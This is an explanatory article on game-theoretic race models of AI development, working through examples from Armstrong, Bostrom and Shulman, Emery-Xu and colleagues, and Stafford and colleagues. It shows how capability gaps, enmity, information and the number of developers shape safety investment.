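# Race models of AI development: how capability gaps and the number of competitors affect safety investment

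## What a race model is

A race model is a game in which several developers compete to be the first to build a powerful technology, and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. The term "game" comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers use race models to work out how careful the competitors will be, and whether that changes when the leader's advantage shrinks or another competitor joins. Much of the recent work concerns advanced AI, though some researchers apply the same mathematics to biological weapons and other dangerous technologies.

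AI developers may be careless even if they all believe that carelessness could cause a catastrophe for every one of them, because caution takes time and a developer who takes it cannot be sure that anyone else will. This runs against what *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls "a widely held intuition", that a large enough disaster will deter premature deployment. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most capable systems so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. But the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

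### The parts of the game

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a model with all the usual parts. Two states race to build a dangerous new technology. Each starts with a capability, a number between 0 and an upper limit μ that represents its research strength, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow the work, so a state's performance in the race equals its capability minus its safety level. A state with capability 2 performs at 1.1 if it chooses s = 0.9 and at 1.3 if it chooses s = 0.7. The winner uses the technology, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

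Competitors hurry to win the prize. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state's payoff is 1 for winning safely and 0 for a disaster, whoever causes it. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity (written η in the paper). At e = 0 a state values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1 it values it no more than a disaster. Companies compete for a commercial prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), models AI labs that are more likely to win this prize the earlier they arrive.

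Race models differ in what developers choose. In the simplest version, each developer sets its safety level once, at the start. In Gan's model, labs choose what share of their computing power to use for research on stronger models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a pause to full speed, while the level of capability that counts as safe rises at its own steady rate.

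All of these models include a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that harms every developer, whoever causes it. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it permanently ends both firms' profits. Because the harm is shared, a lab that takes a risk bears only part of the expected loss. If three labs each have 100 to lose, a shortcut that adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster raises their combined expected loss by 3, but the lab that takes the shortcut bears only 1 of that. Gan calls this gap the hazard externality.

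A rival's recklessness can further weaken the deterrent effect of catastrophic risk. If a developer is certain that its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, it faces the same catastrophe whether it races or waits, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes roughly this argument, which depends heavily on that certainty. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and respond, and a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

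The last part of a race model is what the developers know. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three cases: no developer knows any capability, even its own; each knows its own but has to guess its rival's; or all capabilities are public. The equations for winning and for disaster are the same in all three, but a developer who can see a rival close behind will often choose differently from one who has to guess.

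### Nash equilibrium in a race of two

This example combines these parts, using invented numbers. Developers A and B have equal capability, and each can be careful (s = 0.9) or hasty (s = 0.7). A developer gets 100 if it wins safely, 20 if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one is hasty, it wins three-quarters of the time. Each cell below gives A's expected payoff, then B's.

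| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 54, 54 | 33, 57 |
| **A hasty** | 57, 33 | 42, 42 |

The 57 is A's expected payoff when A is hasty and B is careful. A wins safely with probability 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, which adds 52.5 to A's payoff. B wins safely with probability 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, which adds another 4.5.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either developer can raise its expected payoff from 54 to 57 by turning hasty. Mutual haste is the only equilibrium. A developer who turned careful while the other stayed hasty would fall from 42 to 33, so neither changes course, and each gets 42 when both could have had 54. Each still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 30 percent.

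Game theorists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. Both developers rank disaster last, and each does the best it can given what the other does, so neither is reckless or confused. The trouble is that one developer can achieve little alone. A promise that bound both would take them back to 54, but a decision by A alone to be careful, with B still hasty, would lower A's payoff by another 9.

### Contest success functions and decisiveness

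The assumption that a hasty developer beats a careful one three times in four did a lot of work in that example. Economists call a rule of this kind a contest success function, which Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, defines as giving each player's probability of winning as a function of all players' efforts. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two common forms. In the ratio form, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two efforts raised to a power m, so a side with twice its rival's effort wins with probability 2/3 when m = 1 and 8/9 when m = 3. In the difference form, which both Emery-Xu and colleagues and Gan use, only the distance between the two sides counts:

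chance that developer 1 wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two performances and exp is the exponential function. In the example, A and B have equal capability, so a hasty developer leads a careful one by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 in performance. With m = 5.5, the hasty developer wins 75 percent of the time.

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably a small lead wins it. (Gan calls it contest sensitivity and writes it as κ.) Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, derive the formula by assuming that each side's result is its effort plus a random disturbance. When m is close to zero, the outcome is almost entirely luck. As m grows without limit, the stronger side always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers must search a wide range of ideas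 for one that works.

Changing decisiveness (m) alone can create or remove the dilemma. The next table varies only m, keeping the prize, the enmity and the two safety levels from the example. Two careful developers still get 54 each, and two hasty ones get 42 each.

| Decisiveness m | Chance that hasty beats careful | Payoff to haste against care | Payoff to care against haste | Nash equilibrium |
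|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 46.6 | 48.2 | both careful |
| 3 | 65% | 51.6 | 40.9 | both careful, or both hasty |
| 5.5 | 75% | 57.0 | 33.0 | both hasty |
| 20 | 98% | 69.1 | 15.4 | both hasty |

At m = 1, cutting safety improves a developer's odds too little to justify the extra risk, whatever the rival does. At m = 3, each developer does best by matching the other, and two outcomes are stable. At m = 5.5 and above, cutting safety is the better choice whatever the rival does. Hirshleifer found something similar in contests with no risk of disaster. Under the difference form with low decisiveness, both sides may spend nothing on the fight and share the prize. This can't happen under the ratio form, because if one side makes no effort, the other can win the whole prize with the smallest effort. The choice of contest function can therefore determine much of a model's result.

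### From patent races to a race to the bottom

Race models of AI development developed from economic models of patent races, in which several firms spend money on research and the first to make the discovery takes most of the reward. Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980), and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) related the structure of a market to the speed of its research, and Reinganum extended the approach soon after. In much of this early work, a firm's past research did not improve its current chance of success, so no firm could pull ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), let firms accumulate experience, which made the size of a lead matter. In some of its races, firms that are nearly even compete hard, and a firm that falls far enough behind drops out.

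In those races, the loser only wastes its research budget. AI race models keep the competition but add a risk of disaster that everyone shares. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modeled a race in which each team has a safety level and the best performer is certain to win. They concluded that extra teams, enmity and even better information can all raise the danger. Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 patent paper, returned to the subject with Koh in 2026, and they identify the shared risk of disaster as the difference between their model and the older ones.

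In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in prose, with only a generic two-company payoff table, that competition can lead AI companies to cut safety work. Markets, liability law and regulation normally push companies toward safe products. They argue that these pressures are weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Competition then makes speed more valuable. When one company trims its safety work to move up the ranking, its rivals' expected places fall, and they trim too. This "race to the bottom" can continue until winning is barely worth having. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not end up in the same place. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation,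 liability and market forces make established industries pay for more of their safety failures.

They also treat trust as separate from the payoffs. On their account, a company should take care if doing so has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the other company is to do the same. In the m = 3 row above, A should be careful if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above roughly 31 percent. Below that, distrust is enough to start the race, even though both companies would prefer the careful outcome. At m = 5.5 trust does not help, because A does better by rushing even if B is certain to be careful. Only a change in the payoffs, through fines, liability or a smaller prize, can then make care the better choice.

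The argument by Askell and colleagues depends on there being at least a moderate advantage from being first, and they acknowledge that latecomers in many markets do better by learning from the front-runner. They describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. In this scenario, they expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close, because a small gap increases what a company gains by cutting safety when others don't, and each company knows the others have the same incentive.

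### Open-weight models

An AI model's weights are the numerical parameters, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Such a model is usually not fully open source, because the developer keeps the training data and training code. Publishing the weights is permanent, because nobody can recall copies that others have stored.

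Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba all released open-weight models in 2025. A leading company therefore has little lead time to use for safety work and several developers close behind it, which is the situation that worried Askell and colleagues. But a follower that gives its model away may also make being first less valuable, since customers can soon download something nearly as good. In the example above, cutting the value of a safe win from 100 to 50 and keeping everything else the same, including m = 5.5, is enough to make mutual care an equilibrium again, although mutual haste remains one too.

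## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, solved step by step

Most of the literature on AI races goes back to a model that Armstrong and colleagues published as an eight-page technical report in October 2013 and in a journal in 2016. Gan (November 2026) still names it first among earlier models of AI competition. The model is simple enough to solve by hand.

### The rules of the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues generalized this model to build the two-state race described earlier, so the two share most of their rules. A developer's score is its capability minus its safety level s, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The payoffs are 1 for a safe win, 1 − e for a rival's safe win and 0 for a disaster. Unlike in the two-state race, there can be any number of developers, n, and the one with the highest score always wins. Each developer's capability is random and independent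 of the others', with every value between 0 and μ equally likely.

A developer that goes from full precautions to none gains exactly one point of score, and μ determines how much that point matters. If μ = 0.5, the weakest possible developer can beat the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps them. If μ = 10, one point seldom changes the developers' ranking. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, describe μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

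To find the equilibrium, suppose every developer is following some plan and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, which slightly raises its chance of winning. If both it and the rival it overtakes have safety s, winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so winning instead of losing gains it es. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes its AI more dangerous by ε. In equilibrium, the expected gain and loss are equal. The three information cases differ in how much a small cut improves the chance of winning.

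### Nobody knows any capability

If no developer knows even its own capability, all of them are in the same position and choose the same s. Each wins with probability 1/n. A developer that cuts its safety by ε overtakes its best rival only if that rival was ahead by less than ε, and the chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. So the gain is (ε/μ) × es and the loss is ε × 1/n. Setting them equal gives

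s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

Five developers with e = 1 and μ = 2 all start at full safety. One of them considers cutting its safety by 0.01. The cut raises its chance of winning by 0.005, and a win is worth 1 more than a loss, so it gains 0.005. It would have won anyway one time in five, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, so it loses 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The gain is larger than the loss, so it cuts, and so do the others. As they all become less safe, winning is worth less. At s = 0.4 the gain from another such cut has shrunk to 0.002, the same as the loss, and the cutting stops. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers might reach the equilibrium through a series of small cuts made in response to one another.

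With only two developers, the same first cut gains 0.005 and loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so neither has a reason to start. The extra rivals make each developer less likely to win without making the cut any more effective, and a developer has little reason to worry about the safety of an AI it will probably never launch.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this case. Research groups knew their resources fairly well but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it, so in effect they did not know their own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the case as a lower bound, since states usually have some idea of how to build the technology they are racing for.

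### Each developer knows only its own capability

Now each developer knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. Its strategy is a rule, s(x), that sets a safety level for each capability it might have. Suppose that all developers use the same rule and that a more capable developer always gets a higher score. Otherwise, a strong developer would do better by discarding some of its capability. A developer with capability x then wins if all n − 1 rivals have less than x, which happens with probability (x/μ)^(n−1).

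A cut of ε now goes further than before. More capable rivals put part of their extra capability into safety, so their scores rise more slowly than their capabilities, at the rate 1 − s′(x), where s′(x) is the slope of the rule. A gain of ε in score therefore carries a developer past every rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) above its own. Its chance of winning rises by

ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / ((1 − s′(x))μ^(n−1)),

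and each extra win is worth e × s(x), because a rival it only just overtakes has nearly the same capability and so the same safety. The loss is ε(x/μ)^(n−1). Equating the two and cancelling leaves

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x)).

A straight-line rule, s(x) = kx, solves this equation. Its slope is k, so e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, and

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 2, a developer with capability 1.5 chooses s = 0.75. It wins with probability 0.75, so cutting s by another 0.01 would lower its expected payoff by 0.0075. The cut would also let it beat a rival up to 0.02 ahead in capability, which adds 0.01 to its chance of winning. Each win is worth 0.75, so this raises its expected payoff by the same 0.0075.

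Here weak developers take the most risk. A developer with capability 0.2 chooses s = 0.1, because it will win only if its rival is even weaker, and it has little to lose by gambling. At e = 1, each developer faces the same problem as a bidder in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Capability corresponds to the item's value to the bidder, the score to the bid, and safety to the winner's profit. As the number of bidders rises, each bids closer to its full value and makes less profit if it wins.

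### Everyone knows every capability

When all capabilities are public, only the two strongest developers matter. Call the stronger one the leader and the other the follower, and let Δ be the gap between their capabilities. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To beat it, the follower has to make up the gap by being less safe, so it must choose a safety level just below s − Δ. If it does, it wins and gets about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower is indifferent when

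s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses that safety level, again with a maximum of 1. The follower would overtake it at any higher level, and any lower level would add risk without benefit because the leader would already be winning.

Suppose the leader has capability 1.5, the follower has 1.1, and e = 0.5. The gap is 0.4, so the leader chooses s = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. To win, the follower would have to choose a safety level just below 0.4, for a payoff of about 0.4. If it stays behind, it gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the leader chose s = 0.9 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5, for a payoff of about 0.5, compared with 0.45 from losing. At e = 1, the follower gets nothing if the leader wins, so the leader chooses only s = 0.4.

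Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model allows for luck, get the same rule for the leader when they make the race perfectly decisive. They also find that when the gap Δ is smaller than e, the follower's safety level is (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.4 in the example. This leaves the two scores exactly tied, and the leader wins ties. At e = 1 the follower's safety level is zero, so it drops every precaution and still loses. The follower's low safety does no direct harm, because a loser never launches its AI, but it forces the leader to keep its own safety low.

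The number of developers does not appear in s = Δ/e, so if the gap between the top two is 0.4, the leader chooses the same safety whether there are two developers or two hundred. Adding developers matters only because it tends to make that gap smaller. If the capabilities of n developers are drawn uniformly at random from an interval of length μ, they divide it into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of μ/(n + 1). The gap between the top two is one of those pieces. With μ = 2, it averages 0.67 for two developers and 0.33 for five.

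### The probability of disaster

The safety rules give the winner's risk of disaster, 1 − s, for particular capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues averaged this risk over the random distribution of capabilities to get the overall probability of disaster. With private information, the average is over the capability of the strongest developer, which has a mean of μn/(n + 1). With public information, it is over the gap. In the table, K is en − e + 1, the capability at which a developer with private information takes full precautions.

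| What developers know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own, x | x/K | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ < K; otherwise (K/μ)^n / (n + 1) |
| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same plus (μ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n) |

The next table works these out for two levels of enmity, two capability ranges, and races of two and five.

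| Enmity e | Capability range μ | Developers n | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 16.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 21.9% |

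The direction in which risk changes is more useful here than the probabilities themselves. Nobody has measured the model's inputs, so the 41.7 percent is not a forecast. Widening the capability range or halving enmity never raises the risk. As μ approaches zero and capability stops mattering, developers give up all precautions in every column.

Adding developers raises the risk in almost every pair of rows, sometimes steeply. In the no-information case with e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster rises from zero with two developers to 60 percent with five. Under public information, the risk keeps rising with every developer added, because each one narrows the expected gap a little more.

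### When more developers make the race safer

The exception is the pair of rows with private information, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, where the risk falls from 3.0 percent with two developers to 1.3 percent with five.

Individual developers are less careful in the race of five than in the race of two. A developer with capability 1.5 takes full precautions against one rival but only half precautions against four. However, the strongest developer always wins, and it takes full precautions if its capability is at least K, the full-safety capability, which is 1.5 in the race of two and 3 in the race of five. There is danger only if every developer falls below K. The chance of that is (1.5/5)² = 9 percent with two developers and (3/5)⁵ = 7.8 percent with five. When it happens, the strongest of five is likely to be nearer K than the strongest of two, so the average risk is one in six instead of one in three.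 Multiplying gives a total risk of 3.0 percent with two developers and 1.3 percent with five.

The effect does not last, because each extra developer raises K by 0.5. With nine developers K reaches 5, the top of the range, and almost nobody takes full precautions. The risk is lowest with four developers, returns to 4.8 percent with eight, and reaches 17.4 percent with ten. With e = 1, the exception appears only when the range is wider. At μ = 5, going from two developers to five raises the risk, as the table shows, while at μ = 10 it lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. So the exception occurs only when skill matters much more than haste and developers cannot see each other's progress.

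### Why knowing more usually makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues called their most surprising result "the curse of too much information". The race is at least as safe when no team knows any capability, even its own, as it is under private or public information. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on enmity and on the capability range.

At e = 1, private information is never more dangerous than public information. If safety had no upper limit, the winner's average safety would be μ/(n + 1) in both cases. (Similarly, in auction theory, a seller expects the same revenue whether the winner pays its own bid or the second-highest one.) Because safety does have a limit, a leader whose gap is 1.6 can be no safer than one whose gap is 1, so races with very wide gaps cannot fully offset races with very narrow ones in the average. The winner's safety varies less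 from race to race under private information, so the limit lowers its average less. This accounts for the whole difference between 66.7 and 67.2 percent in the second row of the table. When μ is below 1, the gap can never reach the limit, and the two cases are equally dangerous.

The difference between public and private information becomes large when capability matters a great deal. With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 9.7 percent under public information and 1.3 percent under private information. Doubling μ to 20 roughly halves the public risk, to 4.9 percent, and cuts the private risk to a quarter, 0.3 percent. The public risk comes from two developers having similar capabilities, which can happen anywhere in the range, even when both are very strong. The private risk falls faster because it comes from every developer being weak at once, which becomes rare much more quickly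 as the range widens.

Low enmity can reverse the order, making private information more dangerous than public information. With two developers, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 41.7 percent under public information and 55.6 percent under private information. A follower that knows it is behind and does not much mind who wins has less reason to cut safety to catch up, so the leader can be safer. A developer that does not know its rival's capability cuts safety in case the rival is only slightly ahead. With two developers and e = 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous once μ exceeds 5/3.

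Armstrong and colleagues therefore cautiously advised encouraging developers to share information about their progress when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They added that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which may be needed for any agreement. AI companies now publish benchmark scores for their new models, so today's race looks more like the public-information case than the race Armstrong and colleagues had in mind in 2013.

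### Lowering enmity and merging developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought enmity could be reduced by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects, and agreeing on common aims. With enough trust, developers might also agree to be safer than the Nash equilibrium. They were less hopeful about raising μ, since the technology largely determines how much extra risk speeds up development, but they suggested steering research toward approaches where cutting safety brings little advantage.

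Bova and colleagues studied how AI firms could lower enmity through a windfall clause, an idea they take from O'Keefe and co-authors. Firms that adopt the clause promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. This shrinks the difference between what a firm gets from winning and what it gets when a rival wins, which affects its choices in the same way as a cut in e. Suppose two firms with e = 0.5 and μ = 2 know each other's capabilities, and each values donated profits 0.6 times as much as profits it keeps. Without a clause, each firm's expected payoff, before it learns its capability, is 0.58. If both pledge everything, neither cares which of them wins, so both take full precautions and each expects 0.60. With five firms, the race is so dangerous that a full pledge leaves each better off even if it values donated profits only about a third as much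 as profits it keeps.

The clause works this way only if every competitor signs and every firm believes that the winner will pay. The second condition is hard to meet because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a firm powerful enough to earn such profits might also be powerful enough to break its promise.

Armstrong and colleagues recommended encouraging groups to merge to reduce the number of developers. In the table, going from five developers to two under public information, with e = 1 and μ = 2, lowers the risk from 67.2 to 41.7 percent. But those figures compare races that began with different numbers of developers, and the effect of a merger partway through a race depends on who merges. Suppose five developers have capabilities of 1.6, 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, and e = 1. The gap between the top two is 0.3, so the leader chooses s = 0.3. If the top two merge and keep a capability of 1.6,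 the next rival is at 1.0 and safety doubles to 0.6. If the developers at 1.0 and 0.9 merge and stay at 1.0, safety doesn't change. But if pooling their staff and computers lifts them to 1.5, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises from 70 to 90 percent.

A commenter on *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, concluded that people should hope for a monopoly. Inside the model that is correct, because a lone developer has no rivals and so no reason to choose anything but s = 1. But the model includes only the developers' payoffs. It leaves out whatever customers, citizens and other countries would lose if one company controlled the technology, so it is not enough to judge whether a monopoly would be good. Armstrong and colleagues considered the opposite policy, splitting developers up, which the private-information exception might seem to favor. They thought it would help only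 in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities.

### What the model assumes

Armstrong and colleagues' results depend on several simplifications. In the 2013 report, they named possible refinements, including imprecise information about capabilities, different enmities between different teams, and a race that unfolds over time. In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, they added that their results point the way to safer development if those results persist "in more realistic models and analysis".

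Each developer chooses its safety level only once. A commenter on *AI arms race* objected that a lab's leaders might become much more careful if they came to believe their current work could be catastrophic. Learning about its own progress could then make a developer safer, the opposite of what the model predicts. The single choice also rules out bargaining during the race. In the dynamic model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a laggard can agree to stay out of one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries with it, and this agreement can sometimes be self-enforcing.

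The developer with the highest score is always the sole winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption. It makes competition especially intense in the public-information case, because even the smallest lead in score wins the whole prize.

Raising safety by 0.1 lowers any developer's score by 0.1, whether safety goes from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 1. What a developer learns from safety work doesn't make its system more capable or easier to sell. If the first precautions lowered the score only slightly and later ones lowered it much more, even developers under heavy competitive pressure would probably take the first ones.

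In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a follower that has dropped all its precautions is harmless once it has lost. In some later models, any developer can cause one. A disaster hits every developer equally and destroys the technology's entire value. Bova and colleagues point out that this need not mean human extinction. An accident that led governments to ban the technology everywhere would have the same effect on the developers' payoffs.

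Developers know exactly how much risk each safety level brings, so one that chooses s = 0.4 knows that its AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Enmity is the same between every pair of developers and never exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues note that it could exceed 1 for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's win, but they left such cases out.

Finally, the prize for a safe win is fixed at 1, regardless of when the win comes or how far behind the nearest rival is.

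## How the gap between leader and follower changes safety

When capabilities are public, the leader in the model by Armstrong and colleagues sets safety at Δ/e, the capability gap divided by the teams' enmity, so narrowing the gap always makes the race more dangerous. Economists studying patent races had already found that competitors try hardest when they are nearly level. But a follower some way behind may either give up, which lets the leader relax, or take risks that it would never take if it were level. If it takes those risks, a close race can be safer.

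### Followers who give up

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), two players compete for a single prize that goes to the first to reach a finishing line. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and any effect of competition on its behavior ends after the first stage. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds uncertainty about technical progress. In its main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap between them closes.

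Fudenberg and colleagues found that when a race is too expensive for two firms, the follower should quit unless it has a chance of "leapfrogging", which means overtaking its rival in accumulated research. In one of their models, leapfrogging is impossible because experience grows only with time spent and both firms learn at the same speed. Luck decides who makes the discovery, so a firm that starts a day late has almost the same chance as its rival. It still drops out if the race is too expensive for two, because both firms can see that the leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable, so the follower cannot hope to outlast it.

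A follower can leapfrog the leader when firms see each other's work only after a delay. Suppose, with invented prices, that a patent is worth 100 and that in each period a firm can take one step toward it for 10 or two steps for 30. Neither firm sees the other's current choice. If both finish in the same period, the patent goes to the firm with more experience, or is decided by a coin toss if their experience is equal.

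If both firms are one step from the end, both pay for two steps, and each expects 50 − 30 = 20. If the leader is one step from the end and the follower is two, the follower can draw level only if the leader takes the cheap option. If the leader always took that option, the follower would chase. If the leader always paid for speed, the follower would quit and the leader's extra spending would be wasted. In equilibrium the leader therefore randomizes, taking the cheap option 60 percent of the time, and the follower quits 60 percent of the time. The follower expects to gain nothing by chasing, since 0.6 × 50 − 30 = 0. A follower two or more steps behind always quits, and the leader then takes the cheap option to the end.

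Evidence also comes from real industries. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) matched patents to the accounts of 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They gave more weight to patents that other patents cited more often, and treated thin profit margins as a sign of strong competition. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell. The pattern remained when they used privatizations, the European single market and the rulings of Britain's merger authority to isolate changes in competition that had little to do with innovation.

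Aghion and colleagues explain the curve with a model of two firms that are either level or one step apart. Level firms that compete hard on price earn almost nothing, so each has a strong reason to get ahead, which the paper calls the escape-competition effect. Tougher competition discourages a follower, because catching up would only make it a level firm with those same low profits. Suppose a leader's profit is 0.5 and nobody can copy for free. Going from full collusion between level firms to full price competition then raises a level firm's rate of innovation from 0.71 to 1.00 and lowers a follower's from 0.52 to 0.41.

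The data fit this account. Industries in which firms had similar productivity produced more patents at every level of competition, and the curve was steeper for those industries. However, Aghion and colleagues measured innovation, which may or may not come at the expense of care. Their study supports the idea that close rivals push harder, but concluding that they are also less safe requires assuming that pushing harder means cutting precautions.

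In patent-race models, a follower can work harder, work less or stop, but it cannot take the risk of releasing something it only partly understands.

### Followers who gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing for a strategic advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both states can see both levels. In every period, each state either waits or deploys a version of the technology at or below its own level. A version one level lower is less likely to win than the most capable version the state can build, but it is safer because the state understands it better. At the end of the period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

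A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the game goes on. If both states deploy, the more capable version takes effect first, or the order is random if the versions are equally capable. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without danger, so states have a reason to wait before deploying. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. These are the payoffs of the Armstrong model with 1 subtracted from each, which doesn't affect the states' choices.

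The choice between versions can apply to how a state uses a weapon as well as how it builds one. Stafford and colleagues give the example of President Eisenhower, who let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded. This made a fast defense more certain but also made accidental nuclear war more likely.

Stafford and colleagues illustrate their result with example probabilities for the outcome of a single deployment. The only one their assumptions don't fix is the chance that a level-1 version ends the race, in either a win or a disaster. It must be between 11 and 15 percent, and the example sets it at 14 percent.

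| State's knowledge | Version it deploys | Wins | Causes a disaster | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1, its limit | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| 2 | Level 1, the safer choice | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| 2 | Level 2, its limit | 14% | 11% | 75% |

A state at level 2 has little reason to be reckless, because choosing its most capable version over a safer one raises its chance of winning by one percentage point and the chance of disaster by ten. A state at level 1 has no safer version, so it can either wait or accept an 11 percent chance of disaster for a 3 percent chance of winning.

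Whether a follower gambles on safety depends on its enmity, e, which is how much more it values winning than losing to a rival. Suppose the follower is at level 1, the leader is at level 2, and the follower is sure to lose if it waits. Gambling gives it a 3 percent chance of winning, which is a gain of e, and an 11 percent chance of a disaster, which is worse than defeat by 1 − e. The gamble is worthwhile if 0.03e is greater than 0.11(1 − e), which means e above about 0.79. The follower actually has a 1 percent chance of moving up in each period, but solving the whole model gives the same threshold to two decimal places.

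The next table gives the probability that the race eventually ends in disaster, for two gaps and two levels of enmity.

| Enmity e | Follower one level behind | Follower level with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 40.7% | 6.8% |

At e = 0.5 the follower waits while it is behind, so only the leader deploys, and it uses the safer version. If the follower catches up, both deploy the safer version, and the risk rises very slightly. At e = 0.9 a follower that is behind deploys at once. This raises its chance of eventually winning from 3 to 11 percent and the chance of disaster from 7 to 41 percent. If it then reaches level 2 before the race ends, it has a better option than gambling, and the remaining risk falls back to 6.8 percent.

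In this model, a capability gap makes the race safer when enmity is moderate or the follower is too weak to win by rushing, but more dangerous when enmity is high and the follower is capable. A gap of one level adds 34 percentage points to the risk at high enmity and removes less than a tenth of a point at e = 0.5. The benefit is larger when enmity is low enough for the leader to hold back as well. At e = 0.15, a leader with a one-level lead prefers to wait for full mastery, and the risk is 3.4 percent, half of what it is when the two are equally capable. Below about e = 0.14, neither state deploys before mastering the technology, so the risk is zero with or without the gap.

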